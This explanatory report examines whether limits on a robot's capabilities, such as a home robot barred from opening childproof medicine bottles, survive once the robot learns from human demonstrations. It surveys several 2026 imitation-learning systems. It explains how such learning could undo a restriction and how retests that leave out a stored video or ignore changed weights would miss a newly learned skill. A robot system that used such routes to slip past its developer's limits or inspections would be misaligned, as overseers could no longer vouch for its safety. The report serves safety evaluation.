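# Whether limits on a robot's capabilities hold when it learns by watching people

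## What a capability restriction on a robot is, and what it means for it to survive

A capability restriction on a robot is a limit that its developer sets, before the robot goes into use, on what it can or will do. The developer of a kitchen robot might promise that it cannot light a gas stove, or that it will never hand a knife to a child. Such a promise usually rests on tests run before the sale. But some robots can now learn a task by watching a person do it, in a few cases from a single video, and a robot in use keeps seeing things long after its tests are over. A limit that held during the tests may therefore not hold after the robot has watched people do what the limit rules out.

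Suppose a home robot may open jam jars but must not open medicine bottles, because small children live in the house. Every morning one of the residents takes a pill in view of the robot's cameras, without meaning to teach the robot anything. She presses down on the cap, twists it off, shakes out a tablet and closes the bottle.

### How a learned robot turns images into movement

A learned model called a policy turns what such a robot senses into its next movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, gives the usual form as π(A | o), the probability of the movements A given the observation o. The observation consists of images from one or more cameras, an instruction in ordinary language ("open the jam"), and a reading of the robot's joints. The policy outputs a short run of future movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or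 all of the chunk, takes a new observation and computes the next chunk. The model π0, released in 2024, controls several kinds of robot arm. It needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on one desktop graphics card and can steer an arm up to 50 times a second.

The policy's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model, which are set during training and usually stay fixed once the robot is at work. Most recent policies have a few billion of them. The context is everything the model receives while it runs, including the current images, the instruction, and sometimes demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a robot doing a task.

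Most of the policies in the survey are vision-language-action models. Their developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions. The web training therefore probably gives these models some knowledge of what a medicine bottle looks like. Kadam and Parsa also found that most of them take in only the current moment and keep no record of earlier ones. Such a robot retains nothing about the morning pill once the bottle is out of view, unless somebody later adds the footage to its training data. The problem arises with policies that keep a history, store videos or change their own weights.

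The instruction only partly determines which task a robot does. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a vision-language-action model trained with the instruction hidden still averaged 44.6% success over 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for a model that received instructions. The training and test scenes were very similar, so the model could infer the task from the view alone, and more varied scenes would presumably widen the gap. Even so, a restriction that covers only spoken requests misses much of what can make the robot move.

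A world-action model is a policy that predicts future observations, typically video, along with robot actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) contrasts it with a vision-language-action model, which outputs only actions. In the simplest design, one network generates video of how the task should unfold, and another works out which movements would produce what the video shows. Developers can train the video network on any footage and the movement network on recordings from robots. Film of a person opening a bottle can therefore be used to train the video network, even though it contains no robot movements.

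Longer tasks break down into motion primitives, which are basic movements such as grasping or twisting. Opening a medicine bottle is a good example because roboticists have worked it out in detail. In *Robust Planning for Multi-stage Forceful Manipulation*, Holladay, Lozano-Pérez and Rodriguez (2022) built a planner (a conventional program that searches for a workable sequence of actions) and used it to open push-and-twist childproof bottles. The robot has to press down on the cap while turning it, and a second arm, a vise, or friction with the table has to hold the bottle still. An earlier version of the work, *Planning for Multi-stage Forceful Manipulation* (2021), describes one solution for two arms. One arm moves to the bottle and grips it, while the other moves to the cap, push-twists it, moves again and lifts the cap away. Nearly all of these steps would also work for a jam jar, which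 doesn't need the push during the twist.

### Robots that learn by watching

Robots were learning from watching people long before any of these models existed. In *Learning by Watching*, Kuniyoshi and colleagues (1994) had a robot observe a person assembling blocks. Their system divided the performance into separate operations as it happened, worked out how they depended on one another, and stored the result as a symbolic plan. The robot then carried out the plan in another workspace from a different starting arrangement. Neural networks later made it possible to learn from raw images, but they needed many examples. In *One-shot imitation from watching videos*, Yu and Finn (2018) cite a policy that needed 200 demonstrations to reach well for one fixed object. In 2017 they and their co-authors reduced the number to one, but a person still had to give that demonstration by steering the robot.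 In *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018) replaced it with an ordinary video of a human. They first trained a policy on thousands of human and robot demonstrations of related tasks, so that a small correction to its weights, computed from one new video, would fit it to a new object. Their robot then placed unfamiliar objects in the right container in 93.8% of trials, pushed the right object in 88.9%, and picked up and placed objects in 80.0%. The motions were not new, however, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not shown a robot learning an entirely new motion from one video.

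### Three ways to keep the bottle shut

The developer of the home robot can try to restrict it by making sure it lacks the skill altogether. One method is data filtering, which means leaving every recording of someone opening a medicine bottle out of the training data. This is a large job. According to Kadam and Parsa, NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1.7 trained on 20,000 hours of first-person human video, and some of that video very likely shows someone opening a medicine bottle. The other method is unlearning, in which the developer trains the model on everything and then changes it so that it behaves as if it had never learned this skill. Either way, the robot must still open jam jars, so it will know how to grip, hold and twist, and will lack little more than the ability to press while twisting.

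With a withheld skill, the robot can open the bottle, but the developer trains it not to. The training data might include many scenes in which someone asks for a tablet and the correct response is to draw the arm back. The skill stays in the weights, and the bottle stays closed because the policy tends to respond differently to bottles and jars. This works only as well as the policy can tell them apart by sight, so the robot would probably open an old jam jar in which a resident keeps tablets.

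Blocking an action does not depend on the learned model, because something outside the model, in the controller or the hardware, prevents the movement. One common device is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and alters or stops those that break a stated limit. The analysis by Holladay and colleagues suggests a limit for this case. A childproof cap takes downward force and torque together, while a jam lid, like the nut on a bolt that they also studied, should need torque alone. The filter could therefore limit the downward force whenever the gripper is twisting. However, a robot with one free arm may hold a jar still by pressing it against the table, so the filter would also prevent it from opening some jam jars. A locked medicine cabinet would avoid this problem, at least while the bottle is inside it.

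A log of the policy's output would help to tell the three apart. If the log contains movements that would have opened the bottle, but the bottle stayed closed, something blocked the action. If the arm drew back from the bottle but easily opens difficult jars, the skill is more likely withheld. An absent skill would probably lead to failed attempts, such as a gripper turning the cap repeatedly without pushing down.

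An unreliable robot also produces failed attempts. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control of a robot with two-finger grippers and set it 16 household tasks. One task was to unscrew a bottle cap. Nobody had restricted Astra, but it failed in all three real trials and all three simulated ones, at best getting as far as turning the cap. The gripper cannot turn far enough in one grasp, so the robot has to let go, grip the cap again and keep turning without losing its progress. Astra completed none of the tasks that require this kind of change of grip.

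Such a failure should not count as a safety feature. The benchmark rates a cap that someone has already loosened one difficulty level lower, and Astra succeeded in 47.6% of trials at that level. A gripper that can keep turning without a new grasp would also change the demands of the task. Six failures are weak evidence of the true rate, since a robot that opened 39% of bottles would still fail six times in a row about one time in twenty. Reliability improves with better models and better hands, and developers work hard to improve it. A restriction differs because somebody has named an outcome that must not happen and vouches for a limit on how often it will. An absent skill counts as a restriction only with evidence that the developer built in the cause of the failure and that ordinary improvement will not undo it.

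### What survival means

To state the question exactly, write the policy as π_θ(a | o, c), the probability of action a given the observation o and the context c, where θ stands for the weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, use nearly the same notation, except that the robot's whole history of observations and actions in the current attempt takes the place of o. Let F be the forbidden outcome, here a medicine bottle that the robot has opened, and let θ₀ be the weights on the day of approval. The restriction holds at approval if

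P(F | θ₀, c) ≤ ε for every context c that the testers tried,

where ε is the level of risk that the developer or a regulator has agreed to accept. Now let s be anything the robot may see in use, whether one pill or a year of mornings, and let θₛ and cₛ be the weights and the context that s leaves behind. The restriction survives if

P(F | θₛ, cₛ) ≤ ε for every such s.

This definition is the report's own. It uses the probability for the whole robot, with any safety filter in place, over a whole attempt at the task. One suspicious movement therefore does not count as a failure, but a series of innocent movements that ends with an open bottle does. The definition is demanding because a robot in a kitchen can encounter situations that testers did not choose to try.

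The choice of ε also depends on how often the robot has a chance to break the restriction. If it has one chance a day to open the bottle, with an independent 1% risk each time, the probability that it opens the bottle at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. A low risk per chance can therefore give a household little protection, so ε has to be stated with the period it covers.

Keeping a robot's weights fixed does not guarantee that a restriction survives. The robot may do a new task from examples in its context while θ stays at θ₀, which researchers call in-context learning, and whether the restriction survives then depends on c. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, describe a system of this kind that reached 62% success on new tasks after one human video each. It stores the video and retrieves it when the task comes up again, so the skill persists without being in the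 weights. They also imagine a household robot that keeps learning from the people it lives with, which is almost exactly the medicine-bottle case. However, they note that video does not convey contact forces, so their results may not carry over to childproof caps, where the downward push is the step a camera shows least well.

Other robots update some of their weights, and so change θ, during use, a practice known as test-time training. Huang and colleagues point out that where a system stores what it has learned determines how long the change lasts and what would reset it. Deleting a stored video removes a lesson held in the context, but if the lesson is in the weights, somebody has to restore the old ones. A developer who promises that a restart returns the robot to its approved state needs to know where the robot stores what it learns.

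Medicine bottles are put through a similar test, with children in place of robots. Under *Testing procedure for special packaging* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015), US testers give closed packages to children aged 42 to 51 months, in groups of 50, and allow them five minutes to open them. If a child has not succeeded, the tester opens another package about two feet away, at normal speed and without explanation, and the children try for five more minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail before the demonstration (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015), and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes (US Consumer Product Safety Commission, *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*). In the notation above, ε is 0.15 before the demonstration and 0.20 over the whole test, which allows for some learning by watching.

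A home robot would see far more than one demonstration, so the procedure is only a minimum. The commission's staff also recommend a new test whenever the packaging material, the manufacturing process or the combination of closure and package changes. By the same standard, a robot that changes its own weights in use would need a new test after every update.

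## Learning a task from one demonstration without changing the weights

By that standard, a robot whose weights never change would not need a new test, but it can still pick up new tasks through in-context learning, for instance from a video that somebody adds to its context. The number of demonstrations does not show whether a robot learns this way because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a single demonstration can also be used to update weights. Systems such as WAM-TTT use human video for that purpose.

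The best evidence of what a robot can do with one demonstration and fixed weights comes from three systems published in 2026: HOST (July), GEN-1.5 (August) and Entangle (November).

### Learning a task or recognising it

A demonstration can help a robot that already knows the task. Suppose a home robot learned in training both to open medicine bottles and to put them away. A video of someone opening a bottle then only shows the robot which of the two tasks to do. Language models use examples in a similar way. According to *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), they rely mostly on the examples' format and the set of possible answers, and less on which answer goes with which question.

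Huang and colleagues distinguish this kind of selection from combining known parts in an untried way and from inferring a new rule, both of which are harder. A robot that can press and can twist, but has never done both at once, would have to combine them to open a childproof cap. Some caps open only when two arrows line up, and a robot that had never encountered one would have to infer that rule from the video.

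The difference matters to the developer but not to the household, since the restriction has failed either way once the bottle is open. If demonstrations can only select tasks from the training data, leaving medicine bottles out of the data would be enough to keep the robot from opening them. If the robot can combine skills it already has, the developer also has to worry about the pressing and twisting it learned from other tasks.

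One way to find out whether a robot uses a demonstration is to keep the scene the same and change the video. Huang and colleagues suggest comparing how the robot does with the correct demonstration, with none, and with a demonstration of something else it could do with the same objects. If the robot does equally well without the video, it probably worked out the task from the scene, much as the model in *LangForce* did without its instructions. This comparison cannot show whether the task was new to the robot, because that depends on what the training data contained, which developers often do not disclose.

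### How HOST follows a video

Chen and colleagues built HOST for a robot with two arms, a two-fingered gripper on each, and three cameras. Human videos are hard for such a robot to follow because the person works at a different speed and has hands instead of grippers. A policy that receives the whole video at once also has to identify which part applies now.

HOST therefore works in short rounds. In each round, it first uses the current camera images and a stretch of 24 frames from the video to estimate how far through that stretch the robot has got. It then generates images of what the robot's own cameras should show at four upcoming moments if the robot keeps following the video, and derives 32 small movements that should produce those views. After the robot carries out all 32, HOST shifts the stretch of video to match the robot's new position and starts the next round.

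If the robot had just gripped the cap of the medicine bottle, HOST should find the moment in the video when the woman's fingers close on the cap. It would then generate images of the robot's own gripper turning the cap, and use those images to work out how to move the gripper.

To train the model, Chen and colleagues needed to know which moment of a demonstration matched which moment of a robot's recording. They trained a separate network to match frames by progress through the task. Let f(t) be the frame of the demonstration that matches the robot's recording at time t, and let g map a frame of the demonstration back to a time in the robot's recording. The model learns to predict the robot's images and movements at the times

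g(f(t)), g(f(t) + 1), …, g(f(t) + 31).

A conventional policy learns to predict a fixed stretch of the robot's own future, whatever the demonstrator does next. In HOST, the demonstration determines the prediction target, so a model that doesn't use it is less accurate during training. HOST's matching differed from human labels by an average of 0.6% of the task, compared with 7.9% for matching by clock time.

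Most of the training used no human videos. The researchers took 193,462 recordings of robots doing 229 tasks and used one recording of a task as the demonstration for another. They then added 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. A model that skipped the robot-only stage did poorly, and success rose steadily with the amount of robot data. A robot that can copy other robots may therefore need only a modest amount of further training to copy people.

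The researchers tested HOST on 50 new tasks with 20 trials each, and it succeeded at least once on every task. The 62% average comes from a subset of these tasks on which they also tested other methods. The best other method that received the same human video reached about 19%, and the best that received only a written instruction reached about 17%. One of the instruction-only policies used the same underlying network as HOST and had trained on the same robot recordings, but it still did no better than 17%. The scene and the instruction therefore did not provide enough information for most of the tasks.

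Success depended heavily on how the model used the video. A version that received the entire video succeeded in 21% of trials. Choosing a stretch of video by clock time raised this to 29%, and choosing it by the robot's progress raised it to 45%. Adding training targets that followed the demonstration brought it to the full model's 62%. In a separate comparison, a version that kept those targets but went straight from video to movements reached 34%. Adding the progress estimate raised this to 43%, generating images alongside the movements raised it to 55%, and deriving the movements from the images raised it to 62%.

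These versions all received the same kind of demonstration. A safety tester who tried only the weakest one would have seen it fail four out of five attempts, and might have concluded that the robot could not do the tasks.

HOST also tolerated differences between the video and the robot's surroundings. Success fell by one percentage point under different lighting, four with unfamiliar objects, six in a different scene and nine when a person moved an object while the robot was working. Developers therefore cannot assume that a robot will fail to learn from a video filmed in another kitchen.

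### Stored videos and unchanged skills

Teaching HOST a task took 29 seconds on average, roughly the time it takes to record the video. For comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three policies, training them further on 10, 20 or 50 demonstrations of each new task, which they recorded by steering the robot by hand. With 50 demonstrations, the best policy reached 56%, still short of HOST, and each task took between 4.0 and 4.9 hours.

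Fine-tuning also made the policies worse at tasks they could already do. The researchers measured success on seven old tasks before and after the policies learned a new one from 50 demonstrations. One policy kept 20% of its original success rate, another 22% and the best 43%. HOST kept its old success rate, apart from ordinary variation between trials, because its weights did not change.

This helps the owner but makes the robot harder to check. When a robot suddenly fails at half its old tasks, its owner has a reason to look for a change, but a robot using HOST shows no such sign. If inspectors repeated the approval tests without the new video in the context, they would be testing the same model and should get the same results, even if the robot had learned to open the medicine bottle the day before.

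The lesson is in the robot's library of videos. HOST stores each video with its instruction and an image of the starting scene. When a new request comes in, it computes a score for every stored video:

score = ω × (similarity of instructions) + (1 − ω) × (similarity of scenes).

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the instruction counts. HOST uses the highest-scoring video if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise prompts a person for a new one. In the experiments, retrieved videos worked about as well as new ones.

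This score does not depend on whether the robot is allowed to do the task. Chen and colleagues also warn that, as the library grows, the score may fail to separate tasks whose instructions and scenes differ only slightly. For example, a request to open a jam jar might retrieve a video of someone opening a medicine bottle on the same counter. But watching the videos in a library is far easier than reading a skill out of billions of weights, so a developer could check each video before the robot stores it. Storing skills as videos also makes them easy to pass on, since anyone could presumably copy the file to another robot running the same model.

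### An ability nobody trained for

Chen and colleagues designed HOST to learn from demonstrations. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, an August 2026 post by the robotics company Generalist AI, describes a model that can also do this, though the company never trained it to. Generalist AI had been training GEN-1.5 for more than eight months on physical work in homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere. As the model improved, the company tried teaching it new tasks with fewer gradient steps (single small updates to the weights), going from hundreds to tens, then to one, and finally to none.

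GEN-1.5 has a memory of 30 seconds. To teach it a task, the company places one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in that memory and leaves the rest for what the robot is currently sensing. The model succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts across ten short tasks, which included working zippers, taking money out of wallets and twisting the lid off a glass jar.

Generalist AI does not know why this works. One of its guesses is that physical work is repetitive, so a model trained on enough of it learns to spot a pattern and continue it. If so, other developers' models may gain the same ability from training on more footage of ordinary work. A developer then could not assume that its model is unable to learn from demonstrations just because nobody built that ability in.

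GEN-1.5's prompts contain recorded movements as well as camera images, so the 59% does not show how well it learns by watching people. The prompts come either from a person using a pair of handheld grippers or from the robot itself. Either way, the robot receives an example of the movements it has to make, which it would not get from watching a resident take her morning pill. The company reports that "in some cases" the robot can immediately repeat a task that a person has done with bare hands in front of its cameras, but it gives no success rate.

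When Generalist AI also allowed ten gradient steps on five minutes of demonstrations, about 50 examples per task, success rose to 83%. This is no longer in-context learning, because the steps changed the weights, though by less than 0.15%. The company takes this to mean that the model already contained most of the necessary knowledge. It describes teaching from a few seconds of data, or with one gradient step, as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The small change supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it, because a small change to the right weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

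If a demonstration only reminds a robot of a skill it already has, that would weaken any restriction that relies on the robot lacking the skill, because the robot could fail every test and still succeed after a few seconds of demonstration. Opening a jar is the closest task in these experiments to opening the medicine bottle. After ten gradient steps on jar opening, the robot could also twist the lids off cups and bottles it had never seen. The company does not mention childproof caps among them.

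GEN-1.5 can also combine demonstrations. The company recorded one demonstration of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, and placed both in the model's memory. The robot did one task and then the other, adding movements in between that neither recording contained. In another experiment, a demonstration recorded entirely in a simulator was enough for the real robot to do the task, although the training data contained no simulation. A developer who screens demonstrations one at a time would therefore also have to consider what the robot could do by combining several harmless ones, and could not assume that a person had performed them.

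### Making a robot follow this video and no other

A model trained to copy demonstrations can ignore how the person did the task. If it can infer from the first image that the task is to clear a table, it can clear the table in its usual way. *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this. It is a world-action model that follows a human video without written instructions, and its weights stay fixed at deployment.

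The researchers paired each human clip with a robot recording, matching the viewpoint, the objects and the timing of every grasp and release. For about 5,300 pairs, people watched a robot recording and acted it out in time with the playback. For another 16,000, video-generation software replaced the robot's arms in existing recordings with human hands. Another model then checked that the actions still matched.

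They also added a contrastive loss, a training penalty that depends on how the model's answer compares with the alternatives. For a given human video i, let Aᵢ be the robot movements paired with it and let Âᵢ be the movements that the model predicts. Let Gᵢ be the set of recordings of the same task in the current training batch, including the paired one, and let d be the mean squared distance between two sets of movements. The penalty is

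−log [ exp(−d(Âᵢ, Aᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−d(Âᵢ, Aⱼ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all recordings j in Gᵢ, and τ sets how sharply the penalty responds to differences in distance.

Suppose the batch contains two recordings of a robot reaching a cup, one passing to the left of an obstacle and the other to the right. A model that uses its video only to identify the task may predict a path halfway between them, which leads into the obstacle. This path is equally far from both recordings, so the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty falls towards zero as the predicted path approaches the route shown in the model's video, and rises as it approaches the other route. In the researchers' test of this kind, the score fell from 62 to 20 out of 100 when they trained the model without the penalty.

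Entangle averaged 83.5 out of 100 on six real tasks, including wringing a towel, writing letters with a computer mouse and sweeping up a block with a cup. None of the six were in its training data. When the researchers paired each robot recording with a human clip of a different performance of the same task, the average fell to 41.3. The towel score fell from 76 to 7, because information about the person's goal was not enough for a movement that two arms have to coordinate.

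Each trial starts at 100 points and the researchers deduct points for faults, so the average of 83.5 is not a success rate. In the sweeping task, they deduct only 10 points if the robot fails to get the block into the dustpan. A robot that made some progress in every trial but never got the block into the pan could still have earned the 84 that Entangle scored on this task. This is a reasonable way to measure how closely a robot follows a procedure, but a restriction concerns whether an outcome happens. Under this kind of scoring, a robot could get a high score without opening the medicine bottle, or a low one because it opened the bottle clumsily.

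After further training on 43 simulated tasks, Entangle succeeded in 69.5% of trials on seven other simulated tasks. *Zero-WAM* (2026), another world-action model that follows human video with fixed weights, reached 47.0%. Xiang and colleagues also trained a version of Entangle that received no video, and it reached 46.2%, so the scene alone accounted for a good part of the result. The video made no real difference for putting bread in a basket, where the success rate was 90% with it and 93% without, but it raised the rate for stacking three coloured blocks from 2% to 70%.

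The block-stacking task shows that Entangle uses the video, but not that it learned to stack from it. The tower has to be red at the bottom, green in the middle and blue on top. A robot with no video and no instruction had no way to know the order, so it could have failed even if it was able to stack blocks.

Without any of the paired training, the underlying model scored zero on all six real tasks. A tenth of the paired data raised the average to 40.8. Entangle's developers therefore added the ability to follow a human video, and could have left it out. The case of GEN-1.5 suggests that other developers cannot rely on having that choice.

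Entangle sometimes applied a demonstration to different objects. Given a video of a person sweeping a plastic block into a dustpan with a brush, the robot swept a wooden block into a cardboard box with a banana. Given a video of someone wiping a picture frame, it held and wiped a stand in the same way. It also followed a video made entirely by a video generator. Xiang and colleagues present these as individual cases, without success rates, so they show that such transfer can happen but not how often. In another case, the robot went through the motions of passing a pen from one gripper to the other over an empty table, evidently copying the movements even though they could achieve nothing.

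### What counts as a new task

Other researchers have found robots much worse at this. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 15 versions of nine existing models on tasks absent from their training data. Some versions received a video of a person doing the task, and others received a detailed written description of the video. The best version succeeded in 13% of trials in simulation. On real robots, where people judged the results, the best succeeded in 29%.

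Some of the gap probably comes from the training. These models learned from at most 45 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and the researchers froze the parts that process images and language to keep the comparison fair. They also adapted existing models, whereas HOST and Entangle were built to follow a video. The studies also use different definitions of a new task.

| System | What the robot received | What made the task new | Result |
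|---|---|---|---|
| HOST (Chen and colleagues) | One human video and an instruction | It required a manipulation skill absent from the training data | 62% success |
| GEN-1.5 (Generalist AI) | 3 to 12 seconds of sensor data and recorded movements | The company had not deliberately put the task into the training data | 59% success |
| Entangle, real robot (Xiang and colleagues) | One human video | The complete goal and procedure were absent from the training data | 83.5 out of 100 |
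| Existing models in *The Imitator Game* (Zhou and colleagues) | One human video, or a description of it | The demonstrations, objects and layouts were absent from the training data | At most 13% success in simulation and 29% on real robots |

Generalist AI has the loosest standard for counting a task as new. The company chose its ten tasks without regard to what the training data contained, so the data may well have included some of them. For a different experiment, in which the robot scooped up a block with a dustpan, the company searched nearly 1.9 million scenes and found nothing closely similar.

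Xiang and colleagues searched their training data for the goal and full procedure of each test task. By their standard, wringing a towel counts as new even if the robot has folded towels and twisted other things before. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for compressing demonstrations, reports that its test tasks are absent from the training data but share motion primitives with it.

Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim, since they describe the skills themselves as absent. But whether a skill is absent depends on how broadly "skill" is defined. A robot that has practised 229 tasks has gripped, lifted, turned and placed many things, and a new task will usually reuse some of those movements. HOST's video network also began as Wan2.2, a general video generator that was very likely trained on footage of people doing many household tasks before it was trained on any footage of robots.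 HOST may have lacked recordings of robots doing those tasks but already encoded roughly what doing them looks like.

In all of these systems, a demonstration probably works mostly by selecting, ordering and adjusting movements the robot can already make. Huang and colleagues likewise write that a movement outside the robot's repertoire requires further training. This is only partly reassuring for the developer of the home robot, because if opening a childproof cap is a new combination of old movements, the robot could learn it from a demonstration.

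### Short tasks, frequent failures and missing forces

The failures in these experiments are frequent enough to matter to users. HOST failed in 38% of trials, GEN-1.5 in 41% and the models in *The Imitator Game* in most. Generalist AI calls skills learned in context more brittle than fine-tuned ones. But a low success rate does little to enforce a restriction if the robot can keep trying. Zhou and colleagues describe a 13% success rate as near the floor. At one independent attempt a day, a robot with a 13% chance of opening the medicine bottle has about a 62% chance of opening it at least once within a week, although the true rate for a childproof cap could be far below the average for other tasks.

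Differences between objects were an obstacle only when they changed how the robot had to act. Zhou and colleagues compared four levels of mismatch between the video and the robot's scene, after giving each model ten robot demonstrations of the task. Success was 42% when the scene was the same, 42% when the objects were in different places and 39% when other objects of the same kind replaced them. It dropped to 29% when the robot had to achieve the same result with an object that works differently, such as filling a cup from a tap after a video of someone using a teapot. A robot that had watched someone open one brand of push-and-twist bottle would therefore probably do about as well with another brand, but might fail with a squeeze-and-turn cap. Entangle's banana is a single counterexample to this pattern.

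The tasks are also short. GEN-1.5 has to fit the demonstration and its current observations into 30 seconds, and its makers describe the tasks as simple. Opening a medicine bottle takes only a few seconds, so the time limit by itself would not stop the robot from learning to do it. Fetching the bottle from a cabinet, opening it and bringing someone a tablet would be much harder, although joining demonstrations, as was done for the pencil pouch, may be one way around the limit.

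Force is the most specific obstacle to opening a childproof cap. The video doesn't record contact forces, and HOST outputs only positions, rotations and gripper openings. A robot using HOST can still press on a cap by aiming for a point slightly below it, but a human video doesn't show how far below. Demonstrations with recorded movements, like those for GEN-1.5, may preserve some of this information, because the recording follows the gripper as it pushes the cap down. A resident who records the task with handheld grippers may therefore teach the robot more about a childproof cap than one who takes a pill in front of the robot.

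## Learning that changes the weights after deployment

HOST and Entangle learn from a video without changing their weights. Other robots change some or all of their weights while in use, so what they learn can remain after the context is cleared. To find out how much the new weights contributed, Huang and colleagues recommend restoring the earlier weights and giving the robot the task again.

Test-time training changes only some of the weights, which researchers call fast weights, and leaves the others, the slow weights, fixed. It often does this without any example of the correct movement. In online post-training, the developer keeps training most or all of the policy during working hours and installs each new version when it is ready.

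### A video stored as fast weights

*WAM-TTT* (July 2026) describes a method for adding fast weights to a world-action model. Half of the original model predicts video and the other half produces movements, and the two exchange information at every layer. The researchers attached small extra networks only to the video half, but these networks can still affect the robot's movements through the exchange.

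To teach the robot, a person films the task from their own point of view. The model tries to predict the film, and one step of gradient descent adjusts the fast weights W to reduce the error:

W′ = W − η ∇[ L_video + λ Σ L_memory ].

L_video is the error in predicting the film, η is the step size (0.01), and λ sets how much the second term counts (0.04). The sum runs over the layers. After this single step, W stays fixed while the robot works. The calculation uses no robot movements.

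The second term makes the fast weights work as a memory. At each layer, the model converts every piece of the film into a key k, which serves as an index entry, and a value v, which is the information to store under it. L_memory measures how far the small network is from returning v when it receives k. If the network were a single matrix, the best W would be roughly proportional to Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. A query q, computed from the robot's current view, would then return

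Wq ∝ Σ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ,

so the parts of the film that most resemble the current view would contribute most. The real network is nonlinear and only approximates this. In front of a closed medicine bottle, the robot should retrieve what the film showed as the woman reached for the cap.

A robot that learns from a video by changing its fast weights works much like a model that looks up the video in its context, but it no longer needs the file. An inspector would find only changed weights, with no videos to check, although resetting the fast weights to their starting values would erase what the robot learned.

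One small step is enough because the researchers had trained the model to benefit from it, a process called meta-training. They collected 2,286 pairs of human and robot recordings. For each pair, they updated the fast weights on the human recording, measured how well the updated model predicted the robot recording, and adjusted the slow weights so that the next update would help more. Without meta-training, the score for clearing a table fell from 100% to 9%, and the score for swapping two objects fell from 88.9% to 0%, over ten trials of each.

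The main experiment covered nine tasks on three robots, with 25 trials per task, in homes where the lighting, table height and objects differed from those in the laboratory. WAM-TTT averaged 46.2% progress, a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The original model, with no human data, averaged 32.5%, and a version that received the human videos as context averaged 7.1%.

The last figure makes learning in context look worse than it is. The original model had never learned to follow a video in its context, and meta-training alone may not have taught it to. In the laboratory, the same version scored 48.4%, close to the original model's 50.2%. On the swapping task in the homes, a better way of supplying the video as context reached 50.0%, compared with 66.7% for fast weights and 44.4% for no adaptation. HOST's results also suggest that a robot can do well with a video in its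 context if its developers train it to.

*WAM-TTT* describes its test tasks as unseen, but its appendix shows that all nine were in the meta-training data. The researchers filmed the human half of each training pair in the homes where they later tested the robots, and recorded the robot half in a standardised laboratory cubicle. The experiment therefore shows that a film can help a robot do a familiar task in an unfamiliar home, but not that a robot can acquire a skill it lacked.

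This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who relies on the robot lacking a skill, but much less so for one who relies on a skill being withheld. A robot with a withheld skill already knows how to open the medicine bottle, so a method that improves familiar tasks may be enough for it to do so.

### Fast weights that last for one attempt

Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, put fast weights in the part of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 that produces movements. The robot updates these weights at every time step, using its camera images and actions. They reset to values fixed in training at the start of each attempt, so the robot loses what it learned in the previous attempt along with its memory of it. This makes RoboTTT closer to in-context learning than its name suggests. The researchers also describe it as in-context learning, and *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot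 Policies* (2026) treats both RoboTTT and WAM-TTT as forms of memory.

The memory can cover 8,000 time steps, or about five minutes. In one experiment, the robot watched a person assemble an electrical circuit and then had to build the same one. The instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which parts to use and in what order. The robot succeeded in six of ten trials, and a comparison model with a simpler memory failed in all ten. The researchers had trained the robot on 20 of the 80 possible circuits and tested it on others, so each test was a new version of a practised task.

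RoboTTT can also improve during an attempt. The researchers collected 100 recordings in which a person took over whenever the robot made a mistake. In training, the mistakes updated the fast weights, and the model was trained to predict the person's corrections. This raised task completion by 36% over the starting policy. In one trial, the robot missed a screw twice, adjusted its aim each time and hit it on the third try. A robot like this might do better on its second try at a childproof cap than on its first, so testers who stop after one failed try could underestimate the risk.

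### Training during the working session

TIDE, which Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training in Deployment*, changes far more of the model. It continuously trains a world-action model with three billion parameters while a two-armed robot works, and leaves only the text encoder and the video compressor fixed. A person supervises and can take control with a virtual-reality controller. TIDE labels each stretch of 50 actions according to whether the person or the policy produced it, discards stretches that contain both, and trains the model on the rest with their labels attached. When the robot works alone, TIDE gives the model the human label to prompt the kind of action a person would have taken.

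The four tasks were inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. Gu and colleagues gave each policy 20 unaided attempts at each task. TIDE made more progress on all four than either the policy it started from or a policy given an equal amount of extra demonstrations. On the screwdriver task, it reached 80% progress, compared with 65% without the labels.

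Another comparison policy trained on data from a session of the same length, but only after the session had ended. It completed the screwdriver task as often as TIDE did. TIDE had one more success out of 20 on each towel task and two more on the chain, but chance could easily explain differences this small. TIDE's advantage is speed, since each session took less than an hour, including training.

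Brief human interventions can strongly influence this kind of training. In the screwdriver session, the person controlled the robot for about 48 seconds (1,432 of 38,839 recorded time steps). TIDE draws five-sixths of its training examples from the current session and balances them between stretches of human and robot control. If the balance is equal, those 48 seconds supplied about 42% of all the examples.

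TIDE releases a new version after every five successful episodes. The screwdriver session had 41, enough for eight versions in under an hour. If every change of weights required a new test, as the standard for medicine packaging would suggest, the developer would have to repeat the medicine-bottle test eight times in that hour. Returning to the approved robot would require a full copy of the old policy, because TIDE has no small set of fast weights to reset. Gu and colleagues did not test long-term retention or whether the robot could still do other tasks.

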